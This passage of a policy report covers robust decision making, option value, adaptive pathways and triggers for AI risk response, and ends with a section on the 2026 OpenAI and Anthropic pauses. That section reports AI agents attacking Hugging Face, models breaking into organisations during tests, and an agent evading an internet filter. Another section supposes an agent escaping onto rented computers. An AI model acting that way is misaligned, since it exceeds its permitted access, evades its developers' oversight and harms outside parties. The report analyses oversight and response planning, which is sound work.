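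In their pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They compared several ways of setting priorities, including favouring capabilities that help without backfiring or those that nothing else can replace. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these methods. The order changed when the team considered only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions counted as decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use did so in 32 per cent, the highest share.

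If most rules produce the same ranking, a government can start preparing before it decides how cautious to be. But Mengesha and colleagues present the ranking tentatively, as an illustration. They supplied the ratings themselves and did not use a model to calculate what would happen in each scenario. The pilot therefore shows that people can compare AI preparations across many futures, but it does not yet show that the comparison is correct.

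Simulation has gone further on the narrower question of how much decision-making authority an organisation should give an AI system. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests rules for setting that authority when the simulated system may be reliable, improving, noisy or degraded. The proposed rule uses Bayesian updating and gives the system less authority when the evidence about its performance gets worse. The simulated AI behaves as the researchers programmed it to. The exercise shows how to stress-test a rule, but it provides little evidence about policy for frontier AI.

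Other work uses many futures without a computer model. Girven reports that a RAND team ran 52 crisis exercises over a year, using nine scenarios about highly capable AI and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. They averaged about six sessions per scenario, far too few to search systematically for combinations of conditions that make a plan fail.

Four sources give reasons to test AI policies against many futures, but none provides such a test. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenario planning because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios, rather than as single estimates for designing the best policy. Xavier proposes a framework for public bodies in which signs of new capabilities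 or misuse would automatically trigger stricter controls, but acknowledges that he has not tested it. Lempert's 2025 RAND paper makes a general case for these methods in a fast-changing society. He argues that reliance on predictions can undermine trust, and wants experts to work out robust solutions with the people affected.

### Working without a trusted model

Critics can fairly ask what analysts would learn by running a bad model thousands of times. RAND had a similar argument in 1982 about its computer simulations of combat. As British forces sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The developers of RDM later concluded that prediction had been the wrong test, and that the sceptics should have asked whether the models could help the British better decide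 which forces to send.

Bankes called models "exploratory" when analysts use them to see what follows from different assumptions, without claiming that any one set is true. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates this with a comparison of carbon taxes and subsidies for cleaner technology. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the analysts ran it for 1,611 futures whose mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The model was useless as a forecast, but combining taxes with subsidies led to less regret than taxes alone, except where climate damage was small or new technology faced few barriers.

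However, the analysts had kept only futures in which the model reproduced 50 years of economic growth and the past market shares of energy technologies. AI researchers have a much shorter history to check their models against, and it includes no catastrophes. Their simplified models can also leave out what matters most. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, developers race to build advanced AI, and those who skip safety work move faster but may suffer a disaster. The disaster harms only the careless developer, so even running the model many times would teach us nothing about harm to the public.

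Using several models is a partial remedy. The eight-future example assumed that a quick response always reduces the harm to a third. Suppose instead that when growth is fast, even a quick response comes too late, and broken safeguards cause $90 billion of harm whether the response is quick or slow. The response team is then never the best choice on average, however likely the safeguards are to break. Access limits still meet the target in all eight futures. The argument for the team therefore depends on whether officials could act in time, which a government could investigate with realistic exercises before paying for the team.

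### Probabilities in the choice of futures

Analysts using RDM have to decide which futures to include, even though the method seems to avoid probabilities. When the US government drew up 15 scenarios for emergency planning in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats. They accept that their own scenarios have a similar effect, because the mix of scenarios acts as a set of weights when there are no explicit ones.

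In the eight-future example, testing alone fails in 3 futures, or 37.5 per cent. If the analyst splits broken safeguards into two cases, one where attackers trick the model and one where they steal it, there are 12 futures and testing alone fails in 6, or 50 per cent. Counting failures therefore has the same weakness as Laplace's equal-probability rule.

Scenario discovery is less sensitive to this because it identifies the conditions under which a policy fails, not how often it fails. After the split, "safeguards break" still covers every failure, with a density of 75 per cent. That density is the share of modelled futures with broken safeguards in which testing fails, not the probability that it will fail. When safeguards break, testing meets the target only if growth is slow and the response is quick. If that combination then has a 90 per cent chance, testing has only a 10 per cent chance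 of failing. An analyst who leaves out broken safeguards because they seem implausible will find no failures at all. Every range in the model involves a similar judgement, so analysts should publish the ranges and let opponents add their own futures.

The ranking of options also depends on how analysts define failure. If the government lowered its target from $20 billion to $12 billion, testing alone would still fail in three futures, but testing with the response team would fail in four. A simple count of failures would then favour testing alone, even though adding the team cuts the largest loss from $91 billion to $33 billion. Analysts therefore need to check how badly each option fails and whether the ranking changes when they move the target.

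### The price of a robust option

Lempert and Popper describe robust actions as those that should do "a reasonable job" of meeting people's goals, compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. The response team has the lowest average loss over a wide range of probabilities, although it is not the best option in any of the eight futures. Testing alone costs less when the safeguards hold, and access limits lead to smaller losses when they break, but the government has to choose before it knows which will happen.

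The objection is stronger where people have good evidence about the probabilities. If long experience showed that safeguards break only 5 per cent of the time, the average loss would be $8.2 billion with access limits, compared with $3 billion with testing alone. The government would be paying a lot to protect itself from a risk it understood well. Banks with good records of voice fraud, for example, hardly need RDM to decide how much to set aside.

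A policy can do well in nearly every future and still be unacceptable because it leads to catastrophe in a few. Suppose one policy meets its target in 9,990 of 10,000 futures but leads to human extinction in the other ten, while a second narrowly misses its target in 500 futures and never leads to extinction. Counting successes favours the first. RDM lets people use several measures at once, so they can measure extinction separately instead of counting it as one more missed target. They still have to decide how much ordinary benefit to give up to avoid extinction, and may disagree even after seeing all the results.

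### Futures outside the model

Running a model more times does not reveal harms that nobody has put into it. In the eight-future example, a quick response can only reduce the harm. But if hospitals had come to depend on an AI system and officials withdrew it within an hour of discovering a fault, patients might die because the response was quick. Varying the costs and harms in the example a million times would not produce this future.

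Computers can search the less familiar parts of a model. In the study of carbon taxes and subsidies, the analysts based their recommendation on a few of the 30 uncertain inputs. They then had an algorithm vary the inputs they had not examined to look for futures that contradicted the recommendation. It ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found none. This was a demanding test, but it covered only futures that the analysts' own model could produce.

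People have to add anything the model leaves out. An analyst could take a story from dark speculation, or an unsafe action found with STPA, and add it before the next round of runs. In the hospital case, the analyst would add the harm caused by suddenly withdrawing the system. The new runs might show that the response team needs a way to keep essential services running while it shuts the system down.

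## When should one act, and how should a decision be revised as evidence ages?

A government that sets up an AI response team now and leaves access limits for later may never need the limits, but it may also add them too late. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mainly for irreversible decisions.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land keeps both choices open. They showed that if better information is coming, even a person who doesn't mind risk should hold back from some projects whose expected value looks good today. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, with more knowledge, option value.

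Suppose a new AI model has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Releasing it yields 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe. The developer can release it now, or wait for a test and abandon it if it fails. Waiting and testing reduce the payoff by 2.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.95 × 10 − 2 | 7.5 |
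| Wait for a test that misses half the unsafe cases | 0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 − 2 | 5 |
| Wait for the same test, if it also fails a tenth of safe models | 0.855 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 − 2 | 4.05 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer will learn enough from it. The test that misses half the unsafe cases is barely worth the delay, and if it also raises a few false alarms, immediate release is the better choice.

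People who disagree about the danger can still agree to wait for a good test. With these payoffs, waiting for the perfect test is best for anyone who puts the chance of an unsafe model between 2 and 80 per cent. Below 2 per cent, waiting loses more than it gains, and above 80 per cent the developer should abandon the model without testing it. For the test that misses half the unsafe cases, the range shrinks to 4–13 per cent. Better tests therefore help under deep uncertainty partly because the decision then depends less on the disputed probability.

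Option value also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe model quickly and lose only 20, releasing now would be worth 8.5, more than waiting would be, even for the perfect test. A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them. If it instead runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off access, though it cannot undo harm already done.

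### When delay costs more than it saves

Sunstein's point that precaution has downsides of its own applies here too. In the example, waiting for the perfect test is no longer worthwhile once the total loss from testing and delay exceeds 5.

A less careful rival can also change whether the developer should wait. Suppose that while the developer waits, another company may take its place with a model that has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. If that happened, society would expect to lose 1 from the rival's release, or 3 once the wasted test is counted. Waiting is better than releasing only if the chance of being replaced is below about 29 per cent. However, this calculation assumes that an early release by the careful developer would have kept the rival's model off the market. If the rival would release its model anyway, the danger from that model is the same whether or not the careful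 developer waits, so it gives the developer no reason to hurry.

A developer can keep a model under control by delaying its release, but a regulator who waits lets the release go ahead. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention in a complex system may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows much about the disease and may achieve little once it has spread. Option value therefore favours early restrictions that a government can lift, rather than waiting for proof.

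Some economists would rather let companies go ahead and make them pay for any harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies and finds that liability after the event does better than advance restrictions in many cases, depending on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. The case for liability is weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $50 billion that might cause $1 trillion of harm stands to lose only a twentieth of that amount.

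### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Society can also adopt a new technology in some sectors and hold it back in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, the damage in each sector grows with its capability, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

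A planner who wants the best result for society adopts the technology in a sector when

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the disaster comes and the sector cannot switch back)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. If 20 years pass without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent.

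It is best to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If output grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new technology and 2 per cent with the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology's growth rate is 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60. The formula implies that at the higher rate the least dangerous sectors would start adopting sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones would wait longer.

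Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can justify adopting a technology later. A technology that improves faster can do more damage, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. The result holds only when the damage after a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

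The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative. The 20 per cent starting figure is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so using the model requires the kind of probability that is in dispute. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many people use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, trying it early in a few sectors could be worthwhile, a possibility that Acemoglu and Lensman leave for later research. The model is still a useful answer to the claim that rapid progress is always a reason to hurry.

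In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others. Acemoglu and Lensman add that regulators should update such rules as AI becomes more capable and people learn more about its risks.

### Plans with signposts and triggers

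A regulator could update its rules whenever it seemed necessary, or decide beforehand what would make it change course. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for deciding beforehand. Planners first define success, such as no floods and enough fresh water for 100 years. They then estimate each possible action's "sell-by date", when it would stop being good enough. This date comes sooner in some futures than in others.

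The planners then draw the possible sequences of actions as something like an underground railway map, with stations marking the points where they can switch from one action to another. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Of the four alternatives, two would meet the targets for the whole century, one would meet them for only about five more years, and one would meet them for the whole century unless a particular scenario came true. The planners choose a preferred route, the indicators they will watch (signposts), and the values at which they will make a planned change (triggers). They also prepare that change and keep later options open where they can.

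Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. They estimated that current arrangements would be enough for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about 10 more. After that, the Dutch could store more water by letting the lake rise in spring, or they could reduce demand. But they could not let the lake rise if they had already chosen to protect the area from floods by keeping it at its present level and installing larger pumps. Planners can use the map to identify such conflicts before they build the pumps.

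London already has a plan of this kind. The Thames Barrier closes to keep high tides out of the city, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reviews ten indicators, including sea level, to help decide when to raise the flood defences and replace the barrier. The agency changed some of the deadlines after its first full review, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains.

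| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Replace the barrier, if that is the choice | 2070 | 2070 |

According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising at about the rate the planners had expected, which gave no reason to change the 2070 date. But the barrier was closing more often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the agency keep it open on more tides. Planners who tracked only sea level would have missed this reason to act 15 years sooner.

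The Thames plan shows that an agency can change its deadlines before anything fails. But as on the Colorado, nobody can observe how an ordinary plan would have done, a difficulty Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledged in 2013. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers and found that the approach was moving from theory into practice, but that long-term planning and funding were still obstacles.

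### Why lead time matters

The Environment Agency means to choose a replacement for the barrier 30 years before it needs one. Planners who deal with AI have far less time, because the indicators they watch may double several times while they prepare a response. If a capability doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the trigger must be no higher than

danger level × 2^(−L/D)

If the capability doubles every 4 months and the response takes 18 months, the capability will double 4.5 times before the response is complete. Since 2^4.5 is about 22.6, the trigger must be set at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level. The table gives the trigger as a percentage of that level.

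| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 25% |
| 18 months | 17% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Suppose a government decides that AI agents would become dangerous once they could complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month's work. If its response takes 18 months to prepare, it would have to start when agents could complete tasks of about 7 hours. By METR's central estimates, GPT-5.2 was below this trigger in December 2025, at 5.9 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 was above it in February 2026, at 12 hours. Capability jumps when new models are released, so the first model past the trigger may be well past it. Starting from 12 hours, agents would reach 160 in about 15 months, three months before the response was ready. The estimates are also uncertain. METR's range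 for Claude Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, so a sceptic could have argued that no model had reached the trigger.

A low trigger can also fire too soon. If progress slowed after the trigger so that doubling took a year, agents would need another four and a half years to reach the danger level, and the government would have its response ready three years early. Being early does little harm if the response is a trained team, but a lot if it is a ban on useful products.

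The government could reduce both problems by drafting the law, hiring the staff and rehearsing the response in advance. This might cut the remaining delay from 18 months to 6. The trigger could then rise from 7 hours to about 57, and the government would make the expensive part of the decision later, with better evidence.

### Evidence with a sell-by date

The same arithmetic limits how long test results remain useful. Suppose the best available models are at a quarter of the danger level. With a doubling every 4 months, they will reach it in 8 months. If the response takes 6 months, the result justifies waiting for only 2 months, after which the government must test again or begin to respond. Evidence about a single model ages more slowly because its weights stay the same, but it still ages because people find better prompts and tools for the model.

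Xavier recommends that public bodies review their AI arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70 per cent in three months and nearly triples in six. A fixed cycle ensures regular reviews, but public bodies also need to review their arrangements when an important model or incident appears between the scheduled dates.

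Many AI rules can be revised but do not state what would prompt a revision. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, which lets officials change the list of high-risk uses but does not make clear what information they would need. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to foresee every contingency also have limits. A reasonable compromise is to set triggers for the few changes that take longest to prepare and leave the rest to judgement.

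### Filing responses in advance

A trigger is of limited use if everyone responds to it differently, because plans that are sensible individually can fail when combined. Suppose an AI agent escapes onto rented computers. Its developer plans to shut down the model at once, the cloud company plans to keep the computers running so that investigators can study them, and a hospital depends on the same model for its night shift.

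Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and blames it partly on incentives. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays for it, while everyone shares the benefit. Other fields have institutions for this problem. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents.

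Under Mengesha's proposal, a public authority would keep a registry, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a statement of what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the filings for gaps and conflicts, and the parties would practise together. Some filings would stay confidential. To discourage empty promises, companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had filed were met.

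Mengesha recognises that companies might file plans they cannot carry out, that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and that having a registry could make people overconfident. He suggests starting within one country or between two, because a global agreement is unlikely to come in time. Nobody has tried the registry yet, but the escape example suggests that even a short exercise could expose conflicts.

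### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Companies may also fail to cooperate because they do not know how much capability is too much. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested a similar problem on 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought too few. Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and the computer drew the required number at random after they had chosen.

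| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, and a player's incentives explain why. Contributing one more expensive chip costs a player €0.95, after the €0.05 the player gets back. With a range of 10 chips, the extra chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. With a range of 20, it cuts the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75. On average, a player gains from contributing the extra chip only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips.

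Mengesha cites this work as showing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The researchers found that it collapses only when the location is uncertain. In their earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups kept cooperating when they did not know how bad the loss would be.

Students playing for a few euros are an imperfect model of AI companies, which differ in size and can gain a great deal by moving first. If the result carries over, better measurement of AI danger may not change anyone's behaviour until it is precise enough, because narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. The experiment also raises a concern about the registry, since players announced their intentions before buying and broke more of their pledges as the range grew. The bonds are therefore one of the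 most important parts of Mengesha's proposal.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement where the danger point is too uncertain to deter people by itself, and cite the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments could do something similar for AI by attaching a penalty to a definite trigger, so that companies would know exactly when it applied even if the danger point remained uncertain.

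### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which shows how far they relied on triggers they had published beforehand.

| Pause | What led to it | Published trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some internal work on Astra, two weeks of some training, and its largest planned training run | It could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | In part |
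| Anthropic, August: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | No |
| OpenAI, September: most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter | No |

The August pause at OpenAI comes closest to a planned response, because the Critical threshold prompted it, but the company improvised the details.

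Anthropic described its pause of several weeks in a post of 31 August. Its scaling policy could not have triggered the pause because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's case in September is similar. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent evaded a filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced the wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Under either account, OpenAI paused because of something an agent had done, whereas the thresholds in its 2025 framework concern a model's capabilities.

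The improvised pauses had advantages. OpenAI acted within days in September, and people using their judgement can respond to events that no plan lists. But outsiders could not tell beforehand what would lead to a pause, and they cannot easily check whether a pause has ended too soon. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no measure of confidence that others could apply.

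Both companies could add incidents to their signposts. For example, a developer might promise to suspend tool use for its most capable models whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and to resume only after an independent reviewer has confirmed the repair. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule the suspension would have begun two months before the September pause. However, a harmless mistake could also trigger the rule and stop valuable work, including safety research. To limit this disruption, a developer could make the first suspension short and decide in advance what the reviewer must find before extending it.
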